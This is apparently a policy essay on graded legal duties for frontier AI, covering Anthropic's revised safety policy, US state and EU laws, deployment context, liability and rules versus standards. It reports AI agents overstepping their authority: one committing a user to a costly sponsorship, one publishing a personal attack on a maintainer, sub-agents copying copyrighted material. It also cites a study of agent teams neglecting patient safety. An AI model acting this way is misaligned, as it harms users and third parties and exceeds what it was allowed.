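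Anthropic found its lists of controls too rigid, so for future models its policy requires a "strong argument" instead. This resembles the safety case that British operators of hazardous sites must write. The company concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and says that outside bodies should ideally judge it.

Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with a Risk Report, published every three to six months. Each report estimates the residual risk and explains whether the benefits justify it, which moves the policy from setting a limit towards weighing risk against benefit. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

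Version 3.4 keeps this structure and mostly adjusts the reporting. For example, Anthropic must now disclose each redaction in a published report, but may restrict the fully unredacted version to a group of at least 200 employees. The version also narrows the threshold for AI that automates AI research. If AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, leaving overall progress no faster than before, Anthropic does not count that as the "dramatic acceleration" that would cross the threshold.

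### An assessment from GovAI

Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) writing in a personal capacity, disliked version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy at first but came to view it more favourably. Their main worry is that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risk is unacceptable. But they had already doubted that it would pause, and a footnote in the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent ones.

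Under its old policy, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could relax them if others did less. The revised policy begins with weaker commitments, which Anthropic strengthens if others do more or if it has a clear lead.

Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic had a reason not to declare the old thresholds crossed, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The owner of the chemical store had the same motive to keep the number of neighbours below 100. Williams and Freund conclude that admitting constraints is better than leaving in place a promise the company would break in practice.

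That is a good defence of dropping the promise, but it does not show that the remaining protection is enough. As Williams and Freund acknowledge, Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and must seek outside review only in narrow circumstances. They suggest Anthropic could at least have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals.

By one count, 11 other companies have similar frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It has "Critical" capability if it could open up new routes. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical ones also need them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier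 Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, sets separate "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks, and calls for a safety case before the company releases a model that reaches one.

### Compute, revenue and damage

Lawmakers have mostly chosen triggers that officials can check more easily than ability. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois AI Safety Measures Act share the same main definitions, which KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) sets side by side. The EU's AI Act has its own line for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The triggers measure different things:

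| Trigger | Where it applies | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 calculations in training | California, New York, Illinois | How much computing went into the model |
| More than 10^25 calculations in training | EU | The same, with a line ten times lower |
| Developer's annual revenue above $500 million | California, New York, Illinois | The size of the business |
| More than 50 people killed or injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | California, New York, Illinois | The size of the harm that developers must plan for |
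| A named dangerous ability | Developers' own frameworks | What the model could help someone do |

A training-compute threshold works like the 25-tonne threshold for chlorine, since the quantity can be measured and more of it usually means more danger. But a tonne of chlorine stays equally poisonous over time, while developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computing. If their efficiency tripled each year, a rate that Anthropic's policy uses as an illustration, a model that takes 10^26 calculations to train this year would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. It would be just as dangerous, but it would fall far below the American threshold and barely above the European one.

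Officials can adjust which models the rules cover. State authorities must review their definitions every year, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk or accept evidence that one above it does not. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that an overly broad definition burdens relatively harmless models.

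A developer's revenue has no direct connection with how dangerous its models are. Two developers could train identical models, and only the one with sales above $500 million would have to write and publish a safety framework. A well-funded start-up could pass the compute threshold before it had sold anything. The practical argument for the revenue threshold is that small firms can't afford the paperwork. British regulators reject a similar argument when they ignore a firm's size, as did the court that held a boy in a motorboat to the adult standard.

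The damage trigger comes closest to potential for harm. It determines which "catastrophic risks" a framework must cover, and it is limited to incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. HSE's limit for large accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but HSE set a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, while the states require only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". The deaths must come from a single incident, so a thousand deaths in separate incidents would not meet the definition even if a model contributed to all of them.

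### What follows from crossing the line

The three states require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the laws as an apparently coordinated set, to which New York added an oversight office and Illinois added audits. The main differences are:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
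|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Highest penalty for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Highest penalty for later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

All three laws also require developers to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. A $1 million penalty is a thousandth of the damage the laws treat as catastrophic, so it gives a large developer little financial reason to prevent a disaster. The penalty is meant to make developers write plans and report honestly.

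*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the three laws and calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair objection to lists of equipment, but a less persuasive reason to omit any general standard, because "reasonable care" has remained in use through every change of technology since the steam train.

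The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. This describes the state laws well. A developer could publish a weak framework, follow it and pass an Illinois audit, because the auditor checks whether the company did what its framework requires. By contrast, the operator of a major chemical site in Britain must show that it has taken all necessary measures.

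European law goes further than state law. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks, and a code of practice describes how. Providers must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, though LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that this duty depends entirely on what counts as a serious incident. The Act sets separate duties for AI used in sensitive areas, such as hiring.

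### The Senate's duty of care

A proposal being negotiated in the US Senate by Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar would bring American law closer to the ordinary standard of care. Developers would have a duty of care, covering only the most advanced models, to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks" (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, Reuters, 2026). A few days later, Reuters reported that the commerce secretary might gain the power to request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps (*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

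The proposal would use a capability tier to determine which models the duty covered, and a flexible standard of reasonableness to determine how much their developers had to do. In negligence cases, courts usually ask what was reasonable after somebody has been hurt. Under the proposal, an official could ask this before a model's release, and the government could block a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court.

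The negotiators have struggled over enforcement. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl report that the three senators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The company wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill the following week. Four days later, no text had been published, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a dispute over who should run the safety tests.

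The draft would also override state AI laws. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked instead for a federal minimum that states could exceed, with binding standards set by the government. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argued for a single national law, saying that differing state rules are costly and confusing. He was responding to a rival framework from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that, on the day she released it, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for injured people to sue developers.

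By early December none of these proposals had become law. Members of the Congress that takes office in January 2027 want stricter rules, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that a bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. In June 2026, without a new law, the government effectively limited the deployment of Anthropic's most advanced models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI calls this a licensing scheme in practice.

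### Removing the ability

A developer can put safeguards around a dangerous ability or train a model that has less of it. The owner of a chemical store has a similar choice between installing sprinklers and switching to a solvent that does not burn.

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking ability of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which reversed only about a sixth of its gain over the previous model's 33%.

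This choice made especially good sense for Moonshot because it later published the model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the company's classifiers or monitoring, so Moonshot could not rely on safeguards like Anthropic's. But the downloaded model will still lack the missing ability until someone trains it to restore it. The omission also makes the model less useful to people who defend computer systems, because they need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

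Moonshot would get different amounts of credit under these accounts. On the proportional account, any reduction in expected harm counts. Under a capability threshold, a reduction changes the developer's duties only if it brings the model below the threshold. If the threshold were a score of 50%, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 81%, would need the same safeguards as if Moonshot had removed nothing. That may be right, since the model is still very capable, but it gives developers little reason to make reductions that leave a model above the threshold.

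### Is ability a fair basis for duty?

A capability threshold is based on what could happen, regardless of how likely it is. The passenger in the railway station was strong enough to injure several people but owed no special precautions while walking normally. A developer could similarly object that nearly all its users want help with homework or code, and that an ability does no harm if nobody misuses it.

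Some capability thresholds measure likelihood indirectly, which makes the objection weaker than it looks. Suppose that 300 specialists in the world could make a certain weapon, and that one in ten million people with that ability would try each year. An attempt would happen about once every 33,000 years. If a freely available model gave the same ability to ten million people, an attempt would happen about once a year, even though the weapon and people's intentions were the same. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons depends on whether people with only basic training could use the model's help, so it partly measures how many possible attackers there are.

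A developer is also more like the man with a drum of poison in his cellar than the strong passenger. The passenger controls how he uses his strength, but a developer gives a model's abilities to millions of strangers whose intentions it cannot know, or stores the model where thieves might take it. Its duty to find out what the model can do and contain the danger therefore begins before anyone misuses the model.

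Ability is a much worse guide to how much the developer must do after that. Two equally able models pose very different risks if one runs inside a single laboratory and anyone can download the other. Anthropic's policy allows for this in one case. Its threshold for AI that might sabotage important work depends on how heavily people rely on the system and what sensitive assets it can reach, as well as on its ability. Thresholds also leave out the harm that screening can do, since a classifier that blocks a terrorist's question about a virus may block a vaccine researcher's too.

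### When competitors do less

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 was that the total danger depends on every developer. It says that if one company paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its influence. OpenAI's 2025 framework likewise lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

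The argument has some force on the proportional account. Suppose five developers offer equally capable models, and an attacker will use whichever is least guarded. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100 as long as any model is unguarded, and 1 in 1,000 once all five are guarded. If four developers have no safeguards, the fifth would prevent no harm by paying for its own, so it could justify going without them on a cost-benefit calculation. The same is true of each of the others, so all five could calculate correctly and still leave the public facing ten times the risk it would face if every model were guarded.

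Courts have long refused to let an industry set its own standard in this way. In a 1932 case about tugs that went to sea without working radios, Learned Hand held that a whole trade may lag behind, and that some precautions are so necessary that it is no excuse that everyone else leaves them out. The seabed tribunal similarly feared that companies would move to wherever the rules were weakest.

The excuse also works only if attackers can get equally good help elsewhere, so it fails for the developer of the most capable model. Anthropic accepts this in its policy. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a model that could automate AI research, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to match its relevant competitors' safeguards if all of them have strong ones. But it may often lack the information to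 tell whether either condition holds.

When a competitor introduces a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises only to make a significant effort to match it. Once such a safeguard was established, British regulators would treat it as good practice that every firm had to match.

A rule that binds all five developers removes most of the problem, because none of them falls behind the others by obeying it. Anthropic says that outside governance of every relevant developer is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations, and Williams and Freund think the company should therefore campaign harder for regulation. Until such a rule exists, competitors' behaviour may be a reason not to stop work altogether if stopping would protect nobody. But it cannot excuse a developer that leaves its own weights easy to steal or conceals what its model can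 do, because those failures add to the danger whatever other developers do.

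## How does the setting of use change what is owed?

A contractor who sets off dynamite in an empty desert may break nothing but rock. The same charge in a city could bring a wall down on passers-by, so the contractor must clear the street, use smaller charges or dig instead. The two cases differ in deployment context, which covers who uses a dangerous thing, where, around whom and with what powers. Capability thresholds for AI mostly leave this context out, but judges have long taken it into account.

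### The same danger in a different place

Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous and therefore subject to strict liability. One is the "inappropriateness of the activity to the place where it is carried on". In a 1969 Maryland case, a service station had put a large petrol tank next to the well that supplied a family's drinking water. The judges accepted that petrol stations don't usually endanger a community, but they called the location perhaps the most important factor and applied strict liability.

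A place can become unsuitable even if the owner changes nothing. In Alaska, a firm stored 80,000 pounds of explosives on land that the federal government had set aside for the purpose. The surrounding population then grew, and the state's Supreme Court held that the site was no longer suitable. The owner knows what is stored there and can see houses being built nearby, which makes the ruling fairer than the owner may think.

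Even so, location seldom decides American strict liability cases. *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* (Boston, 1999) reviewed about 100 decisions and found that they usually depended on whether reasonable care could control the danger. Illinois Courts cites a 1990 federal decision that a company was not strictly liable for shipping acrylonitrile, a hazardous chemical, by rail through a metropolitan area. Location still affects what reasonable care requires in negligence cases.

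### People with more to lose

Edward Paris worked in a London council's garage and was practically blind in his left eye from a wartime injury. In May 1947 he was hammering at a bolt on a vehicle when a chip of metal flew into his right eye and blinded him completely. The council had not given him goggles. Few employers provided them, and one witness with 37 years' experience had never seen a mechanic wear them for such work.

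Paris lost in the Court of Appeal. Lord Justice Asquith, who had described the gross disproportion test in *Edwards*, thought that the likelihood of injury mattered but its severity did not. The House of Lords rejected that distinction in *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (decided 1950, reported 1951), and the majority held that the council should have given Paris goggles. Lord Simonds dissented because he thought the trial judge had not properly considered how serious the risk was for anyone doing the job, but he agreed that an employer owes a duty to each worker individually and must consider how badly an accident would hurt that worker.

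Some invented figures show why Asquith's distinction fails. Suppose a mechanic has a 1-in-20,000 chance each year of losing the sight in each good eye. A man with two good eyes then has about a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing one, and Paris, who has only one, has half that chance of losing it. If losing one of two eyes counts as a loss of £100,000 and losing all sight as £1 million, goggles are worth £10 a year for the first man and £50 for Paris. If goggles cost £30 a year, the council owes them only to Paris, although he is less likely to lose an eye.

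One person's sensitivity can increase another's liability only up to a point. In a 1954 case in Washington State, a company's blasting frightened mink on a nearby farm during the whelping season, and the farmer lost some of the kittens. According to Past Paper Hero's *Foster v. Preston Mill Co*, the court held that strict liability for blasting did not cover harm caused by unusual sensitivity, even though the company knew about the losses.

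Yet in 1977 the same court took account of an organic farmer's special exposure to a neighbour's crop spraying, because he could lose his organic certification if his crops were contaminated. Section 519 of the Restatement helps to reconcile the cases by limiting strict liability to the kind of harm that makes an activity abnormally dangerous. Spraying is dangerous mainly because chemicals can drift onto other people's crops, but frightening animals is not the main danger of blasting.

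### A car that may use the street but not the freeway

On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless taxis drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the cars kept running on ordinary streets, and that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

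A car travelling at 65 miles an hour has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25, and road workers may be standing in lanes they believe are closed. But city streets have far more pedestrians, so speed alone does not explain the decision. The department relied on repeated failures in one setting. Similar incidents had occurred in May, and Paoletto (2026) writes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that they recurred despite corrective action.

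Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. A negligence claim would therefore have had no harm to compensate, but a regulator can act on a near miss. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, although the order applied only in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

### What makes a setting more dangerous

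For software, physical location often matters less than what people connect the software to and who depends on it. Five features of a setting most increase the harm an AI system could cause.

A system that only writes text can do little until somebody acts on what it writes. If it can also make payments, send messages or delete files, it can do harm directly. A spending cap reduces the worst possible loss without making the system less capable.

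The more people a system reaches, the more harm the same error rate can cause. If a system gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations, a clinic that holds 1,000 conversations a year can expect one such case in a century, while a service that holds 10 million a day can expect 100 every day. Identical copies also share faults, so they may all go wrong together, which is unlikely with a hundred careless employees.

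The harm a chatbot's messages do can depend on how vulnerable the user is. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a proposal for liability law, describes a companion chatbot that gradually starts encouraging a vulnerable user to harm himself. The scenario is based on lawsuits against the chatbot company Character Technologies. The same messages might do no harm to a novelist researching a character.

A human reviewer who catches nine errors in ten cuts the harm by 90%, but only if she has the time and information to check. In one case that Yao discusses, a person reviewed a legal brief, but nobody looked up the decisions it cited, which ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers gave the brief to a New York court and went on defending the decisions after their opponents questioned whether they existed.

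An agent must take all the necessary care before an act that can't be undone, such as publishing a medical record. Some of the care can come afterwards if people can reverse a mistake, as when a user cancels a restaurant booking.

These features can multiply one another's effects. If a bank lets an agent move up to £100 for each of a million customers, a single fault could move £100 million. If the bank can reverse every transfer the next morning, the potential for harm is much smaller.

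### One model in three settings

If a model makes a serious mistake in one task out of 10,000 and people give it a million tasks a month, it makes 100 serious mistakes a month.

In the first setting, the model only answers questions. Users check the answers before acting and notice nine in ten mistakes, so ten mistakes a month take effect. The developer should show users where answers come from and how certain they are, so that users can check them, and should correct faults when they are discovered.

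In the second setting, the same model is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision, and it can spend users' money. If it can spend up to £20,000 without asking, 100 mistakes a month could cost £2 million. Requiring it to ask before spending more than £200 reduces that to £20,000.

Yao describes a real case of this danger, in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organisers he could not pay, and ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend.

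In the third setting, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. The developer no longer knows how many tasks people give the model, and anyone running a copy can remove the spending limit. If the developer finds a fault a month later, it can't recall the downloaded copies, whereas it could fix a model on its own servers for everyone at once.

| | Answers questions | Spends a user's money | Has downloadable weights |
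|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Writes text | Pays and makes agreements | Whatever somebody connects it to |
| People reached | The service's users | Users and those they deal with | Unknown |
| Vulnerable people | The service can add protections | The service can set lower limits | The developer cannot protect them after release |
| Human review | The user reads the answer first | Only if the agent has to ask | Only if the person running it wants it |
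| Undoing a mistake | The user can ignore the answer | Some payments are reversible | Nobody can recall the copies |

Publishing weights also lets researchers examine the model and lets a hospital run it without sending patients' records to another company. But the developer has to do nearly all of its testing before release and assume that some people will remove the safeguards.

### European duties for particular uses

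The EU's AI Act sets duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, but it also sorts AI systems by what people use them for. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, postponed many of these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists the new dates.

| Use | Example | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
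| Banned | Inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons | Don't do it | February 2025 |
| Banned by the amendment | "Nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of people | Don't do it | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk, in sensitive areas | Ranking job applicants | Manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, in regulated products | Controlling a safety function in a lift | The same | 2 August 2028 |
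| Open to confusion with a person | A customer-service chatbot | Tell people they are dealing with AI | August 2026 |
| Most other uses | Filtering spam | No duties specific to the use | – |

The same language model could therefore carry different duties depending on how it is used. A firm could use it to filter spam with no special duties, would have to tell customers who interact with it that it is AI, and could not use it to monitor employees' moods. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027 but have been postponed. Until they begin, people applying for jobs must rely on other protections, such as the laws on discrimination and personal data.

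Sorting by use accounts for vulnerability and human review fairly well. For example, Yao notes that people affected by certain important decisions have a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role. Sorting by use accounts for scale less well, because a system that ranks ten applicants is in the same tier as one that ranks ten million. An agent that can do many jobs is also hard to place, since its use may not be clear until somebody gives it a task.

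### A team can be less safe than one agent

When the setting includes other AI agents, testing one agent alone can understate the danger. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders. In the basic version, the coders could not message one another. All nine agents ran on the same Claude model, and the researchers repeated the comparison with five models, typically about 30 times for each arrangement.

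In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them would bring the average to at least $1,445. No software could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between catching enough cases of sepsis and staying within the cost limit.

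Teams of agents using Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, built software that caught far fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's software did. The gap was about 59 percentage points, or 16 to 17 more missed patients out of 28. It was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A model's result on one task was therefore a poor predictor of how a team using it would behave on another.

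Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents with one part of the program to write were less likely to test the whole program, and less likely to fix it when they saw it missing patients. Across the five models, a single agent scored about 24 points higher than a team. This gap fell to about 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. In the news task, these behaviours explained the gap much less clearly.

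Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write a safety document before dividing up the work. A similar combination worked best when agents running on Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients.

The study covers only Claude models, and its tasks forced a conflict between two goals. Software that missed more sepsis cases also cost less to use, so the teams of agents may have balanced the goals differently rather than done worse work. But a hospital that tested one agent and then used nine could still get much more dangerous software than it expected from the test. Anyone who changes the arrangement of agents should test the new arrangement as a whole.

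### Who owes what

Responsibility can also go unassigned among the people involved. The developer trains the model, a deployer builds it into a service, and a user gives it tasks. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) warns against applying to AI the rule that people are less likely to be liable for an agent they do not control. Under that rule, a company could reduce its liability by supervising its AI less.

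California has closed part of this loophole. According to Yao, the state law AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from citing the system's autonomy as a complete defence.

Kolt suggests dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. The first test fits the duty of care, which depends on the power to prevent harm, while the second is about compensation. A rich developer may be best able to pay for a user's mistake, but its wealth does not show that it was careless.

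On the first test, the duties divide roughly like this:

| Party | What it usually controls | What it owes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, built-in limits and the release of weights | Test foreseeable uses, warn about weaknesses and correct faults where it still can |
| Deployer | Powers, audience, spending caps and human review | Grant only the powers the job needs, test the whole system and keep a way to stop it |
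| User | The task and some permissions | Set clear limits and check important results |

These duties overlap, and one party's failure does not release the others. In the Davos case, Yao would consider holding the developer or deployer liable if the agent could agree to large payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. If Heyneman had knowingly given it general authority to sign contracts, he would share the fault. Someone who downloads a model and connects it to a bank account is both deployer and user, and owes both sets of precautions.

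An AI agent may harm someone who had no part in its use. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after its code contribution was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly let it find bugs and write a blog, and had not reviewed the post. The operator could have read the post before it was published, and the agent's developer could have made the agent ask before publishing.

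Responsibility is harder to trace when agents start other agents. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks for a report on market trends. The agent launches several more, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material that the user never asked for. They propose mapping how each person, company and system contributed, and treating a system's safety design as evidence of whether the people behind it took enough care. This would help a court after harm has occurred. To prevent harm, the developer and deployer need to agree beforehand who will test the finished system, or each may assume the other has done it.

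### A higher standard for specialised agents

Under American agency law, people who act for others must use the care and competence normal for that kind of work, and the standard takes account of any special skills they have. Kolt considers a similar rule for AI, under which an agent built for one field, such as medicine, would face a higher standard than a general-purpose agent doing the same work. Kolt finds this reasonable at first glance, but worries that the rule would lead large developers to avoid building specialised agents, leaving them to companies with less money and weaker safety practices.

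The worry is stronger for AI agents than for people. A company can avoid a higher standard by deciding not to train a medical agent, but Dale Cavallino, the Wisconsin lorry driver, could not give up his 31 years of experience to escape one.

The rule could also penalise the safer product. Suppose a general-purpose agent recommends a dangerous dose of medicine once in 1,000 requests and a medical agent does so once in 10,000. If a court allowed up to 1 in 1,000 for the general agent and 1 in 20,000 for the medical one, the general agent would pass and the medical one would fail, even though the medical agent makes this error a tenth as often.

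A better rule would set the same minimum for every agent that recommends doses, much as the Minnesota court held a boy in a motorboat to the adult standard. Developers could then avoid the minimum only by keeping their agents from recommending doses. A line in the terms of use forbidding medical questions would not be enough if the developer knew that millions of people were asking them. A court could still expect a specialised developer to act on dangers that only that developer knew about.

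### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao proposes a standard of care with four requirements, based on how an agent interacts with its user. The agent must describe any high-risk act and get confirmation before doing it. It must indicate how certain its advice is and where the advice comes from. During long tasks, it must check that it is still pursuing the user's goal. The company that controls the agent's records must keep them in a form that reveals tampering.

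An act is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences. The required care therefore depends on what the agent is about to do, so the same agent could look up flights freely but would have to ask before signing a sponsorship deal. A user can choose a more autonomous mode, but under Yao's standard, telling the agent to "send replies autonomously" does not authorise it to invent damaging claims about somebody.

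Yao argues that courts could apply the standard without much technical expertise, because they could check whether a product has these features. But a confirmation step does little good if users approve everything without reading it, as they may soon do when an agent asks for approval 100 times a day. Yao acknowledges this danger and says that nobody has yet tested the standard against court decisions or users' behaviour.

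The standard also gives little guidance on how much more care a larger danger requires. Under it, a £2,000 payment and a £2 million payment might each require only one confirmation, though the larger one probably deserves a second person's approval or a day's delay. Asking the user also doesn't protect other people. The blogging agent's operator might have approved the attack on the maintainer if asked.

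## Why are graded duties hard to turn into working rules?

Suppose a second person had to approve any payment above £100,000 by an AI agent. Twenty payments of exactly £100,000 would need no approval, and it would be hard to explain why the threshold should be £100,000 rather than £50,000. People who write graded rules for chemical plants, employers or AI developers face similar problems, some of which get worse as the potential for harm rises.

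### Before the event or after it

Lawyers would call the £100,000 line a rule and "reasonable care" a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) explained that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, because somebody has to study the conduct in advance. A standard takes more work to apply, because each firm must guess what a court would decide, and the court must then decide it.

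Whether a detailed rule is worth writing therefore depends largely on how often the same question comes up. Suppose a regulator would have to spend £1 million to work out which precautions chemical stores need, and each firm could get equivalent advice for £20,000. The rule is cheaper if there are more than 50 firms. Britain had roughly 1,400 major chemical sites in 2009, so separate advice for each would have cost about £28 million. With only ten developers of frontier AI, separate advice at the same price would cost £200,000, and a detailed rule might be out of date before it took effect.

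Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow the law if they can cheaply find out in advance how it applies to them. This matters most for disasters, because a court that explains what reasonable care required only after a store has exploded cannot protect that store's neighbours from the explosion.

The amount of detail is a separate choice from the timing. A rule can be as crude as "no store within 200 metres of a house" or run to hundreds of pages. Kaplow's *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* (1995) showed that finer distinctions control behaviour better but are harder to learn and apply, and some people will choose not to learn them. A scheme with thirty tiers could protect people less than one with four if small firms stopped trying to find out which tier they were in.

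The best compromise is probably to put the duty and a few broad tiers in legislation and let a specialist body set and revise the numbers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends this for thresholds, testing measures and reporting formats, because AI changes quickly. Where a danger is too new for any list of precautions, a regulator can require a safety case from the operator and judge it before the activity starts. The standard is still flexible, but the operator learns what it requires before anyone gets hurt. This works only if the regulator's staff can tell a good safety case from a bad one.

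### Counting what is easy to count

Training compute is an easy proxy for danger to use, but a fixed threshold becomes less accurate every year as developers learn to train more capable models with the same amount of compute. How officials should adjust the threshold depends on which models they want to cover. If they want to cover every model above a certain level of danger, they have to lower it over time, which will bring in more and more developers, including much smaller ones. To cover only the most advanced models, they have to raise it as the leading developers use more compute.

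Compute also fails to reflect changes in capability that barely alter the training total. A developer can make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools or more time to work on each answer. Moonshot made a model less capable at hacking by leaving material out of the training data, and officials who only counted calculations would hardly have noticed.

Under European law, the test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if its compute exceeds 10^25 calculations, as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability*. This is better than using compute as the definition. The European Commission can also consider benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the quality of its training data and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Kierans and colleagues found it unclear how most of these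 factors would count towards a decision.

An easily measured proxy, such as compute, is best used to decide which models to test. Suppose developers release 200 models a year, of which four are dangerous. Testing a model properly costs £500,000, and the safeguards for a dangerous one cost £20 million. Testing all 200 would cost £100 million. If a low compute threshold left 50 models to test, including the four dangerous ones, the tests would cost £25 million and the safeguards £80 million. Requiring safeguards for all 50 would cost £1 billion.

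Officials can set a screen low, because a model that crosses it only has to be tested. They should also test a few randomly chosen models that fall below it. If any are dangerous, the screen no longer catches every model it should.

### Forty-nine employees

When a French firm reached 50 employees, it had to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and share profits with staff, among other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used this threshold to estimate how much firms would give up to avoid such duties.

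The study used French tax records from 1995 to 2007, covering about 2.2 million firms a year, and based its main estimates on manufacturing firms with 10 to 1,000 employees in 2000. Firm sizes normally follow a power law, in which the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. In France, the pattern broke at 50 employees. There were too many firms just below that size, too few between 50 and about 59, and fewer than expected at every larger size.

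They explain this with a model in which better managers run larger firms. Some managers who would otherwise employ 52 or 55 people stop at 49, because the extra output is worth less than the cost of the duties. Firms just below the line were also unusually productive, as one would expect if some were staying small to avoid the duties. And 12% of firms with 49 employees had the same number the next year, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52.

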